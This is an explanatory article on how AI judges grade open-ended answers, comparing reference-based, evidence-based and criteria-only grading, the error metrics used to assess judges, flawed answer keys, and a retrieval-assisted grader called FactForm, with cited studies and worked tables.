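# What to give AI judges so that they credit valid answers nobody expected

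## What an AI judge is given, and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI judge is a language model that reads an answer and gives it a score or a verdict, such as correct or incorrect. Researchers and companies use AI judges to grade open-ended answers because human graders are slow and costly. Researchers call this method LLM-as-a-judge. The judge often marks down a good answer because it differs from the one the question's author had in mind. How often this happens depends a good deal on what the judge is given when it grades.

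The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) lists the main uses of AI judges as evaluation, training and building datasets. Evaluation mostly means benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models 158 pairs of text puzzles and had another model, GPT-4o, mark each answer 0 or 1. They used a judge instead of exact text matching because right answers to their puzzles take many forms, and some of the puzzles have no solution.

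In training, the judge's verdict becomes a reward. A model produces several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the judge receives the prompt, the answer and one criterion at a time, and returns true or false. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the positive weights. A grading error does more harm here than on a benchmark because the model learns from it.

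Before release, developers also use judges to estimate how often a model breaks a safety policy or wrongly refuses a request, and these estimates inform release decisions (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025, *Balanced Accuracy*). Anthropic reports the result of an "automated behavioral audit" in its assessment of its Mythos 5.1 model. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, one model probes the model under test in simulated scenarios, and a separate judge model scores the tested model's behavior on roughly 30 dimensions.

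### Three kinds of grounding

Every judge reads the answer, and most also read the question. A judge's grounding is anything else it has to grade against. Suppose the question is "Which country has the most people?" and a model answers "India". The answer key, a list of reference answers that someone accepted as correct before grading, dates from 2020 and contains only "China".

The answer "India" deserves the credit. In the United Nations policy brief *India overtakes China as the world’s most populous country*, Hertog, Gerland and Wilmoth (2023) expected India's population to reach 1,425,775,850 in April 2023, matching and then passing mainland China's.

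In reference-anchored grading, the judge compares the answer with the key, so India fails. Even a judge that can recognize a valid answer missing from the key may not be allowed to credit it. *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (2026) instructs its judge not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the key's. Longer answers can be graded the same way. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, the judge reads the case, a model solution and the essay, and scores how well the essay agrees with the solution.

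Evidence-anchored grading checks the answer against sources, test runs or proofs that bear on the question. Given the United Nations figures, the judge can mark "India" correct. But evidence can be uncertain. Hertog and colleagues called the crossover date approximate, partly because India had last held a census in 2011, so a question about spring 2023 would be hard to grade with confidence. The answer key was right in 2020, so if a question gives no date, the judge has to guess which year the asker meant.

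Criteria-only grading uses neither a reference answer nor outside evidence. The judge might have two criteria, "names a single country" and "supports the choice with a recent population figure". An answer of "India" with a plausible figure would probably pass, but so might "China" with one, unless the judge model learned the newer fact in training. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, uses this kind of grading. Its judge receives the output and one criterion, and passes the output if the substance is there, whatever the wording. For example, an answer about misaligned incentives need not contain the phrase "principal-agent problem".

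A rubric is a list of criteria with points or levels, written either for many tasks or for a single one. A criterion in a task-specific rubric can amount to a reference answer, as "names China" does. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a training method, RaR, that generates a rubric for each prompt from expert answers, and such a rubric can easily lack whatever the experts left out. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, the judge sees the rubric and the model's planning brief but never the packet of source documents. The designers wanted the judge to measure the brief against the rubric without being influenced by its own reading of the scenario. As a result, the judge cannot use the packet to justify crediting a sound move that the rubric lacks.

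Many judges in use combine these. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) introduces FactForm, a grader that accepts an answer if it matches a reference and otherwise consults a short factual note drawn from Wikipedia.

### Five kinds of valid unexpected answer

A valid unexpected answer is one that deserves credit even though the person who wrote the key or rubric did not foresee it. These answers arise for different reasons, and what helps a judge credit one kind may not help with another.

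In the mildest case, a valid answer uses **other wording** than the key, such as "0.5" for "1/2" or "the Republic of India" for "India". Rule-based programs often reject such answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four configurations of widely used math checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. *TinyV* (2025) attributes such rejections mainly to ordinary language in the answer or the key. A language model given the reference answer can often recognize that a reworded answer matches it, so in this case the judge may need no other grounding.

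With **a stale or incomplete key**, the judge needs facts from outside the key. Better matching does not help, because India and China are different answers. Feng and colleagues found that the references for a question about the largest city in Ohio still listed Cleveland, so a judge given only those references scored the correct answer, Columbus, 0. Incomplete keys are the more common problem for questions with several good answers, since a key seldom covers the whole outcome space, the full range of answers that people or models give.

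**Another route to the same result** is typical of mathematics and law. A reference solution may prove by induction that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², while the answer proves it by arranging dots in a growing square. A judge that looks only at the result passes both, but one that compares steps may reject the answer. Nagl (2026) reports in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* that the judge in BenGER, a benchmark of German case solutions, disagreed with human graders most on presentation and on results reached by a different path from the reference solution's. Giving the judge criteria for a sound step, or checking the steps directly, would work better than giving it a single worked solution.

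Sometimes an answer reaches a different result and still deserves credit. For example, two law students may read the same facts and argue well for opposite conclusions about whether a contract is valid. Each has reached **a different but defensible conclusion**, which German examination law protects. Nagl explains that examiners must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, though a weakly argued one may earn fewer points. Looking up facts rarely settles such a case, so the criteria have to give credit for the argument without requiring a particular conclusion.

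**A new finding** is the hardest case. A question might ask for the fewest multiplications known to suffice for some calculation. The answer key gives the record when it was written, but the answer gives a method that needs one fewer. Every published source agrees with the key, so searching for evidence would make wrongly rejecting the answer look more justified. Only running the method or checking a proof can show that the answer is right. When people cannot easily do that unaided, the problem belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI work that is hard for them to check.

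These kinds can overlap. One question in the study by Feng and colleagues is about the home of the comic character Dame Edna Everage. The reference answers give Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the answer was "Melbourne". The mismatch is partly due to wording and partly due to a key that is narrower than the question.

### Wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts can make two kinds of error. It can reject an answer that deserves credit (wrongful rejection, also called a false negative or strict error), or credit an answer that doesn't deserve it (wrongful acceptance, also called a false positive or lenient error). The rates of these two errors have different denominators. In the invented example that follows, a judge and careful people have graded the same 1,000 answers.

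| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer deserves credit | 555 | 45 | 600 |
| Answer does not deserve credit | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The wrongful rejection rate is 45 out of 600, or 7.5%. The wrongful acceptance rate is 20 out of 400, or 5%. Balanced error, the average of the two rates, is 6.25%. Overall agreement with the human verdicts is (555 + 380) / 1,000, or 93.5%, which would make most people happy with this judge.

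Suppose that 50 of the 600 good answers were unexpected, and that the judge rejected 40 of them. Its wrongful rejection rate is 80% on unexpected answers and under 1% on the other 550. Neither the table nor balanced error shows this difference. People can see it only if someone labels the unexpected answers and counts them separately.

These errors can greatly distort a comparison of models. This judge gives the first model a pass rate of 57.5%. Suppose a second model is equally good, with 600 answers that deserve credit, but 200 of them are unexpected. At the same rates, the judge would accept about 436 of the 600, plus 20 bad answers, and report a pass rate of about 46%.

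Collot and colleagues give the formula for the simpler case in which errors fall on all models alike. If *x* is the true share of good answers, the judge reports

(1 − wrongful rejection rate) × *x* + wrongful acceptance rate × (1 − *x*).

The measured gap between two models is therefore the true gap multiplied by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, which equals 1 minus twice the balanced error. For the invented judge this factor is 0.875, so a true gap of 10 points is measured as 8.75 points and the models stay in the same order. Gupta and Joshi find the same factor in the mathematics of training rewards. They also distinguish random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the answer. Rejecting answers because they are unexpected is a systematic error, so no uniform correction would restore the 12 points that the second model above loses.

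Balanced error still has a clear advantage over plain agreement when good and bad answers are unequal in number. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 cases, of which 8.3% were safety violations. The first judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless cases; the second caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because it did better on the harmless cases, which were far more numerous. But its balanced error is worse, at about 25% against 19% for the first.

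Many judges give scores between 0 and 1. For these, Feng and colleagues define the lenient error as the average score that incorrect answers receive, and the strict error as the average amount by which correct answers fall short of 1. One judge they tested had only the references and gave yes-or-no verdicts. Its strict error was 0.198 and its lenient error 0.027, which average to a balanced error of 0.112. Any report should include both errors, because the average alone doesn't show that this judge erred mostly by being too strict.

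Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. That figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, not the wrongful rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. In the invented table, 45 of the 425 rejections were wrong, or 10.6%, while the wrongful rejection rate is 7.5%. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing how many correct answers the checkers accepted.

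### Validity, reliability and the agreement statistics

Educational measurement, the research field behind school and professional exams, has dealt with these problems in human grading for decades. Researchers in the field call what a test is meant to measure, such as knowledge of world population or skill in legal argument, the construct. Differences in scores that come from anything else, such as handwriting, length or a harsh grader, are construct-irrelevant variance. A geography test with a 2020 answer key introduces such variance because it partly measures whether a model's knowledge is as old as the key. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* (2022), a study of 1,329 human raters on American English tests, counts raters' errors of judgment as a source of construct-irrelevant variance and treats them as a threat to validity, the degree to which scores support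 the use someone makes of them.

Reliability, by contrast, is how little a score changes with the grader, the run or the occasion. It is lowered by rater drift, a change over time in how severely or accurately a grader scores work of the same quality. But a judge that rejects "India" in all of a thousand runs is perfectly reliable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI judges on picking the better of two answers. Two of the judges scored above 0.95 for consistency across repeated runs, yet the share of wins for the answer in one position was more than ten percentage points away from an even split.

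Studies of graders often use three statistics. Cohen's kappa measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It equals (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance), so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Quadratic weighted kappa adapts this to ordered grades by penalizing each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of three grades is penalized nine times as heavily as a gap of one. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between graders or from noise.

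Human graders often do poorly on these measures, so a judge with a mediocre score may still do as well as they do. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the average of all 17. The judge in *MA-Bench* reached a kappa of 0.54, compared with the experts' mean of 0.43, though the comparison rests on only 190 verdicts.

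Kappa is often much lower than raw agreement. Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a popular set of paired answers, has a kappa of about 0.48. Kappa's correction for chance probably explains only part of the gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two equally likely verdicts. Their raw figure also leaves out pairs that people had called a tie. Collot and colleagues object that kappa can fall towards zero when one verdict is rare, and that it measures agreement between two graders when the aim is accuracy against a known truth.

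The invented judge has a kappa of 0.87 but rejects four out of five unexpected answers. A more serious problem is that the human verdicts may be based on the same answer key as the judge's. Feng and colleagues took answers from EVOUNA, a public collection whose labels record whether answers match reference lists, and had annotators look up the facts. They estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in their sample were factually correct. Anyone who validates a judge against the original labels will count the judge as right when it rejects those answers.

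## Grading against a reference answer

The simplest way to grade against a reference answer is exact match. A program accepts an answer if its text is identical to an entry in the key, usually after ignoring capitals and punctuation. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it rejects "the Republic of India" if the key has only "India".

Some methods allow inexact matches without using a judge. Overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with the reference. Embedding methods turn both texts into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. Neither is dependable on long answers. Nagl cites a study of legal summaries in which experts' scores correlated at 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE and at 0.07 with BERTScore, an embedding-based metric.

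People still have to decide what counts as the same meaning when an AI judge compares an answer with the reference. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested thirteen models as judges and set rules for answers that are less specific than the references and for answers that add a lot to them. Designers also choose how much authority the reference has. In *Inject or Navigate?* (2026), a comparison of ways to search legal documents, the judge prompt describes the reference as "authoritative ground truth" and has the judge decide which of two answers reflects it more accurately.

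A perfect judge of equivalence accepts every answer that matches the key in meaning and rejects all others. It therefore rejects valid answers that an incomplete key leaves out, and accepts invalid answers that match a wrong key. A better judge model will not fix either error if it still grades by the key.

### The case for a reference

The strongest evidence for references comes from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026). Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts gave three verdicts on each of the 1,200 answers, marking an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the experts reached no clear verdict.

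Five of the models then served as judges. Each graded answers with no reference, with a reference it had written itself, and with one written by a person. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the experts when the judge graded one answer at a time.

| Judge | Could answer the question: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: human reference |
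|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge did much better than chance on questions it had got wrong itself. A human-written reference closed most of that gap. It also mattered more than the choice of judge. In both groups of questions, Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of the five judges, agreed with the experts better with a reference than GPT-4o did without one. Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had already reported in *Reference-Guided Verdict* that models given a reference could grade questions they had answered wrongly.

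References that the judge wrote for itself made its grading worse on questions it could not answer. When GPT-4o picked the better of two answers to such questions, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own. A model can still draft the references if people check them. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, kappa across the five judges was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's checked answers and 0.46 with none.

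These judges date from 2024, and current models could presumably answer many of the questions that the judges failed to answer. The same problem would then arise on harder questions, whose answers people are also least able to grade.

A judge without a reference tends to be too generous. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they often credited incorrect answers. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of the verdicts, depending on the setting, and where people had graded the same answers, the changes generally agreed with the human verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before trusting a judge to work without them. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judge models rated answers to 5,000 prompts, and the scores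 bunched near the top of the scale. The paper suggests that this happens because most answers look strong when judged in isolation.

Judges that are given a reference answer tend instead to reject correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, reports a check on a judge that had the official answer to each question. Wrongful rejections made up 10.8% of all verdicts and wrongful acceptances 0.9%. People considered 72% of the answers correct, so the judge rejected 15% of the correct answers and accepted about 3% of the incorrect ones. Feng and colleagues found a similar imbalance, with 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones in 624 answers.

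In *Beyond Case Law*, people agreed with the judge almost 99% of the time when it accepted an answer, but thought 28% of the answers it rejected were correct. A match with the reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, while a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

*No Free Labels* could hardly have revealed this weakness. Its questions were meant to have unambiguous answers, so valid unexpected answers were probably rare. The experts who graded answers to the financial questions could see the reference, so they may have marked some valid ones wrong too.

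### A sufficient answer treated as a required one

A correct reference shows that one answer is good enough, but a different answer may also be right unless the question has only one right answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *REVISEVAL*. The instruction was to classify "Happy, Joyful" into the correct word group, and GPT-4 wrote a reference answer that put the two words in the group of synonyms. GPT-4 then compared two other answers, one of which was "Emotions", and faulted both for not mentioning synonyms. It called synonyms central to the instruction, although the instruction did not mention them.

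Their experiments suggest when this matters most. On MT-Bench, they first picked, without a judge, whichever of two answers had the higher BERTScore against a GPT-4 reference. These picks matched people's preferences more often when the answers were closer to the reference. A judge without a reference was about equally accurate at every level of similarity.

They then compared GPT-4 as a judge with and without references on several kinds of task. In the table below, a ratio above 1 means the reference improved the judge's agreement with people. The ordinary references came from GPT-4 for the two sets of general instructions, MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, and from people for the rest.

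| Task | Similarity of answer and ordinary reference | Ratio with ordinary reference | Ratio with adapted reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Translation | 65.1 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
| Describing data in words | 59.1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| MT-Bench | 25.0 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Summaries | 23.5 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| AlpacaFarm | 13.0 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| Story endings | 12.9 | 0.74 | 1.05 |

The reference helped most in translation, where answers stayed close to it. It did the most harm with story endings, since there are many good ways to finish a story. But the benefit didn't rise steadily with closeness. Descriptions of data were almost as close to their references as translations were, yet the reference didn't help there.

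The last column shows Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, which is to make a new reference for each answer. A model revises the answer to improve the quality being graded, and the judge compares the original with the revision. A good answer should need little revision, so it should stay close to its reference whatever approach it took. When the judge compares two answers, the model revises one of them, chosen at random, and can consult the other.

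Adapting the reference repaired the damage on story endings, but outside translation the gain over using no reference was at most 6%. On LLMBar, a test of precise instruction-following where there is usually a single best response, an ordinary GPT-4 reference was slightly more accurate than an adapted one (79.9% against 79.0%).

The method also depends on what the reviser knows. If the reviser misses a factual error, it will polish the wrong answer, and the judge will get a reference that repeats the error. The poor results with self-written references in *No Free Labels* suggest that this could be a serious problem on hard questions. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate the revised texts for correctness, but a rater with the same gap in its knowledge would miss the same errors.

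A reference answer can mislead a judge even when the judge also has the source material. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had judges look for errors in news summaries. Showing them the source article raised their precision, the share of reported errors that were real. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The judges may have reported legitimate differences between two good summaries as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

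Law exams also have several defensible answers. In the *BenGER* benchmark, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) told their judge to grade against the model solution but to award comparable points for defensible alternatives that fitted the task and rested on sound reasoning. They also told it to assess any later steps affected by an early error as if the student's earlier result were right.

The BenGER judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each solution on ten dimensions adding up to 100 points. To check its scores, three people independently graded each of 45 solutions without knowing its origin. On the 30 solutions that people had written, half of them with AI help, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the average human grade and differed from it by 10.8 points on average. That is a large error, but the human graders also disagreed a great deal, with the highest and lowest of the three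 grades 23.9 points apart on average. On the 15 solutions that models had written, the correlation was 0.64.

The scores on individual dimensions directly show only one of the two main sources of disagreement noted earlier, which were presentation and alternative paths. Agreement was lowest on formal correctness and terminology, which are matters of presentation. The scores do not isolate solutions that took another path, so the size of that effect is unclear. Nagl's later review of legal grading notes that nobody has tested a grader with alternative solutions and lists this as an open problem.

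The judge was less generous than the human graders to solutions that shared many words with the reference solution. This counts against the simplest explanation, that the judge favors the reference's wording. With only 45 solutions the evidence is weak, but it suggests that the judge has more trouble with an unfamiliar line of argument than with unfamiliar phrasing.

### Wrong keys

A key can also contain answers that deserve no credit. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions whose answers several groups have since checked. One of them, the research organization FutureHouse, estimated that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology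 answers are wrong* attributes this partly to the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answers fully. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. Other reference answers were merely too narrow. One question about metal fatigue requires an assumption about the maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice, so a model that picks 1 million fails even if its reasoning is sound.

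*HLE-Verified* (2026) is a corrected version of the whole benchmark. It revises 1,170 items and places another 689 in a separate set of uncertain ones. These counts include faulty questions as well as faulty answers, so they do not give the share of wrong reference answers. Seven leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had contained an error.

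Krumdick and colleagues found a similar problem in MT-Bench. Of the 40 references they took from it, all written by GPT-4, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning, and they corrected these before running their experiment. They also tested wrong references, which they made by editing good ones to change the final answer. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges was 0.21 with these wrong references and 0.46 with no reference. The judges mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, though occasionally a judge noticed that the reference was wrong and overruled it.

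Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied how often judges overrule a reference. They took questions from four public datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. For each question they also wrote two sentence-long answers, one matching the correct reference and one matching the wrong one. Thirteen judges graded both answers against both references. The researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it followed from the reference the judge had been given, even if that reference was wrong.

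Many judges did not follow the false references. When the researchers replaced the references for science questions with random ones, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The most common failure was rejecting an answer that plainly matched the false reference. Larger models were not consistently better at following the false references.

Lee and colleagues treat overruling the reference as a defect, because the judge was supposed to grade against it. For someone who wants to know whether an answer is true, overruling is partly a safeguard, since it lets the judge credit a right answer when the reference is wrong. But it is a poor safeguard, because the judges overruled references most when they had strong knowledge of their own and least on facts that change quickly. A model trained before India overtook China in population might therefore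 reject a correct, updated reference or accept an outdated one.

Judges were also more likely to overrule a false reference when it looked odd. A random replacement might name someone who had never played football as the best goalkeeper. Most judges followed the replacement much more closely when it was plausible, as wrong keys in real benchmarks usually are. GPT-5 followed even the random ones, with 95.3% accuracy on the science questions. That figure averages its verdicts on the two answers, so it must have rejected at least 90% of the true ones. If newer judges follow the reference as closely, errors in the key will pass almost directly into the scores.

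Disagreement with an answer key is an easy way to spot possible errors in it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two had wrong keys, and the rest were hard or depended on images or on other questions. *An Audit of Measurement Quality and Answer Bias* (2026) describes a key for classroom polls that one person had derived from lecture transcripts. Most of the class had chosen a different answer on 90 items, and a second reading of the transcripts led to corrections on 28 of them.

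Both checks can miss many flaws in the answer key. If most test takers make the same mistake as the key's author, few will disagree with the key. If one model finds a valid answer that all the others miss, its disagreement looks like an ordinary error.

### The usual remedies

Adding more references helps with any alternative that somebody can list. A second accepted value would settle the fatigue question, for instance. Rare answers are harder to collect. Suppose that one valid answer in fifty takes an unusual approach, and that whoever writes the key gathers independent answers from five experts. The chance that all five miss the approach is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. With twenty experts it is still 67%, and an even chance of finding the approach would require 35. A question may have many such approaches, each rare but together making up a good part of the valid answers. Feng and colleagues used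 questions that came with lists of references, and gaps in those lists still caused most of the strict errors.

Looser matching helps with answers that are close to the reference. In *Beyond Case Law*, the judge rejected some answers that were consistent with the reference but less specific, while human graders accepted them. A looser standard would accept those answers, but it could also accept ones that don't answer the question. For example, "a city in Ohio" is consistent with "Columbus" but doesn't tell you which city is the largest. Looser matching also can't help when a valid answer differs in substance from the reference, as "India" does from "China".

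The remaining option is to tell the judge that other answers may be correct, as in BenGER. Nagl and colleagues still found disagreement over alternative paths. A rubric that repeats the reference can undo the instruction, and theirs may have done so. Full points for completeness required the student to recognize all the essential problems in the task or the model solution, and full points for emphasis required the same priorities as the solution. A student whose defensible first step made a later problem irrelevant could lose points on both, even if the judge credited the result.

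Instructions may also have only a limited effect on how a judge uses a reference. Lee and colleagues tried the opposite instruction, telling GPT-4o more firmly to keep to the reference it was given. On the science questions with random replacements, this reduced the accuracy lost to a false reference from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, though it reduced the loss when the replacements were plausible.

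A judge that is allowed to accept answers that don't match the reference has to decide from its own knowledge whether they are right. In *No Free Labels*, judges in that position did little better than chance on questions they could not answer themselves. A judge that can solve the question may assess unexpected answers well, but a weaker one would probably start crediting wrong answers that are stated confidently.

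## Grading against evidence gathered for the question

A judge can also look up the facts. FactForm, the grader by Feng and colleagues, does this for short factual questions when an answer does not match the key.

### How FactForm reaches a score

Before any answer comes in, a language model reads only the question and writes up to three short search queries for the English Wikipedia. A program collects up to six pages and keeps about 4,000 characters from them, giving priority to paragraphs that share words with the question and the queries. The model then condenses these passages into a factual note of at most six sentences. It is instructed to include every acceptable answer in the passages, along with qualifications such as a change over time. If the passages don't settle the question, the judge gets no facts from them.

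The judge then receives the question, the reference answers, the note and the answer to be graded. In a single call it fills in a form with five fields, always in this order:

1. **Commitment.** Does the answer commit to one answer, offer several, or give none?
2. **Reference relation.** Is it equivalent to a reference, more specific, less precise, only part of what the question asks for, or different?
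3. **Note verdict.** If the answer did not match a reference, does the note support it, contradict it, or leave the matter open?
4. **Knowledge verdict.** If the answer is different and the note leaves the matter open, does the judge itself believe the answer is correct?
5. **Material error.** Does the answer state something false about the very thing the question asks?

Each path through the judge's choices has a fixed score, which a program looks up. The last two columns below show how often answers took each path in Feng and colleagues' later test, and how many of those answers human annotators considered correct.

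| Path through the form | Score | Share of answers | Correct among them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No substantive answer | 0 | 0.8% | 27% |
| Several candidate answers | 0.25 | 2.1% | 69% |
| Matches a reference | 1 | 55.3% | 98% |
| No match, note supports it | 1 | 6.8% | 81% |
| No match, note contradicts it | 0 | 19.7% | 9% |
| Less precise than the references, note silent | 0.85 | 0.4% | 88% |
| Only some of the items asked for, note silent | 0.6 | 0.6% | 67% |
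| Different, note silent, judge believes it | 0.75 | 2.2% | 95% |
| Different, note silent, judge unsure | 0.5 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Different, note silent, judge disbelieves it | 0 | 11.1% | 10% |

A material error multiplies the score by 0.25. The result is the form score, *B*. The judge also estimates the probability, *h*, that a careful human fact-checker would accept the answer, and the final score is

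*s* = 0.9*B* + 0.1*h*.

The small share for *h* separates answers that took the same path. Including it raises the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen incorrect one from about 95% to 98.5%, counting ties as half. The designers set the scores in the table by hand, but the exact values matter little, since 729 alternative tables gave nearly the same overall error.

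For the question about the largest city in Ohio, the references still list Cleveland. The answer "Columbus" commits to one city, so the judge compares it with the references and marks it as different. The note supports Columbus, which gives a score of 1, and the judge finds no material error, so *B* stays at 1. In one of two runs, *h* was 0.99 and the final score was 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999. If the note had not addressed the answer, the judge would have had to rely on its own knowledge. If it then accepted the answer and set *h* to 0.9, the score would have been 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.765.

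The outdated answer, "Cleveland", would match the references and get a 1 without being checked against the note. Only the check for a material error could lower that score. FactForm is therefore much better at crediting a right answer that an outdated key lacks than at rejecting a wrong one that the key contains. Wrong answers that matched the key were rare in the test, but because more than half of all answers matched a reference, they still accounted for much of FactForm's remaining error.

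### Why the search never sees the answer

If the judge searched for the answer it was grading, it would tend to find pages that support that answer. A search for "China most populous country" would still turn up plenty of old pages that support "China". FactForm avoids this by writing the note from the question alone. The judge then grades every answer to a question against the same evidence, and one note can serve thousands of answers.

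The disadvantage is that the model bases its search on the question, so it may miss pages that support an unusual answer. The instructions even let the model put a likely answer in its query if it is confident that this will help, which may skew the evidence toward that answer.

A one-sided note can do more harm than an empty one. If an answer gave a method that beat the published record for the fewest multiplications, the note would still list the old record. The judge would mark the new figure as contradicted and give it 0 for *B*, without reaching the field for its own belief. If the note had left out the record, a judge that could follow the method might have given the figure 0.75.

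In the test, 9% of the answers that the note contradicted were correct. These made up a little under 3% of all correct answers, which seems a small loss. But the test used trivia questions, most of which have one accepted answer. The rate could be far higher among surprising answers, which the test did not count separately.

When the first search finds no support for a disputed claim, a designer could add a second search for the claim itself, including evidence against it. FactForm has no such step. Searching for the claim would bring back some of the risk of finding only sources that agree with it, so the judge would need to weigh the sources instead of treating one supportive page as proof.

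### The test on fresh answers

Feng and colleagues finalized the method and then scored 998 answers from EVOUNA, each to a question they had not used before. Two annotators looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the references or the scores, and a third settled their disagreements. This process labeled 384 answers correct or incorrect. The researchers weighted these labels so that the results represent the whole sample. All the AI judges in the table ran on the same model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

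| Grader | Balanced error | Strict error | Lenient error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact match | 0.416 | 0.821 | 0.010 |
| Any reference appears in the answer | 0.171 | 0.284 | 0.058 |
| Judge with references, five levels | 0.116 | 0.161 | 0.071 |
| Judge with references, score from 0 to 1 | 0.116 | 0.169 | 0.062 |
| Judge with references, yes or no | 0.112 | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| FactForm | 0.077 | 0.082 | 0.073 |

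FactForm's whole advantage comes from rejecting fewer correct answers. It accepted wrong answers more often than the yes-or-no judge and at least as often as the five-level judge. The choice of judge therefore depends partly on what share of the answers is likely to be correct. If both kinds of error are equally bad and the rates in the table hold, the yes-or-no judge has a lower total error when fewer than about 28% of the answers are correct, which could well happen on a very hard benchmark.

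FactForm's gain came on answers that the original key-based labels mark as incorrect, where the key was weakest. Its balanced error on these answers was 0.156, about half that of the judges with references only (0.316 to 0.346). On answers that those labels mark as correct, the yes-or-no judge did better, at 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244. If a key is complete and current, a search may add cost without improving the grades. FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer for two runs, roughly four times as much as a judge with references only.

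An earlier set of 26 answers shows the effect of evidence more directly. The original labels marked them all incorrect, but annotators judged them factually correct, so a perfect grader would give each a 1. Mean scores were between 0.291 and 0.339 for judges with only the references, and between 0.645 and 0.780 for judges with retrieved facts. Evidence restored roughly half to two-thirds of the missing credit. However, the sample is small, and FactForm's designers had used these answers to develop it.

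The note accounted for only part of FactForm's lead. Without it, balanced error rose from 0.077 to 0.087, still below the 0.112 of the best judge given only references. So much of the benefit must come from the rest of the form, which lets the judge use its own knowledge when an answer doesn't match. This probably works well on trivia, because a current model knows most of the answers. The note should matter more for obscure facts and for facts that changed after the judge's training. Adding the same note to the judges given only references lowered their balanced error by about 0.02.

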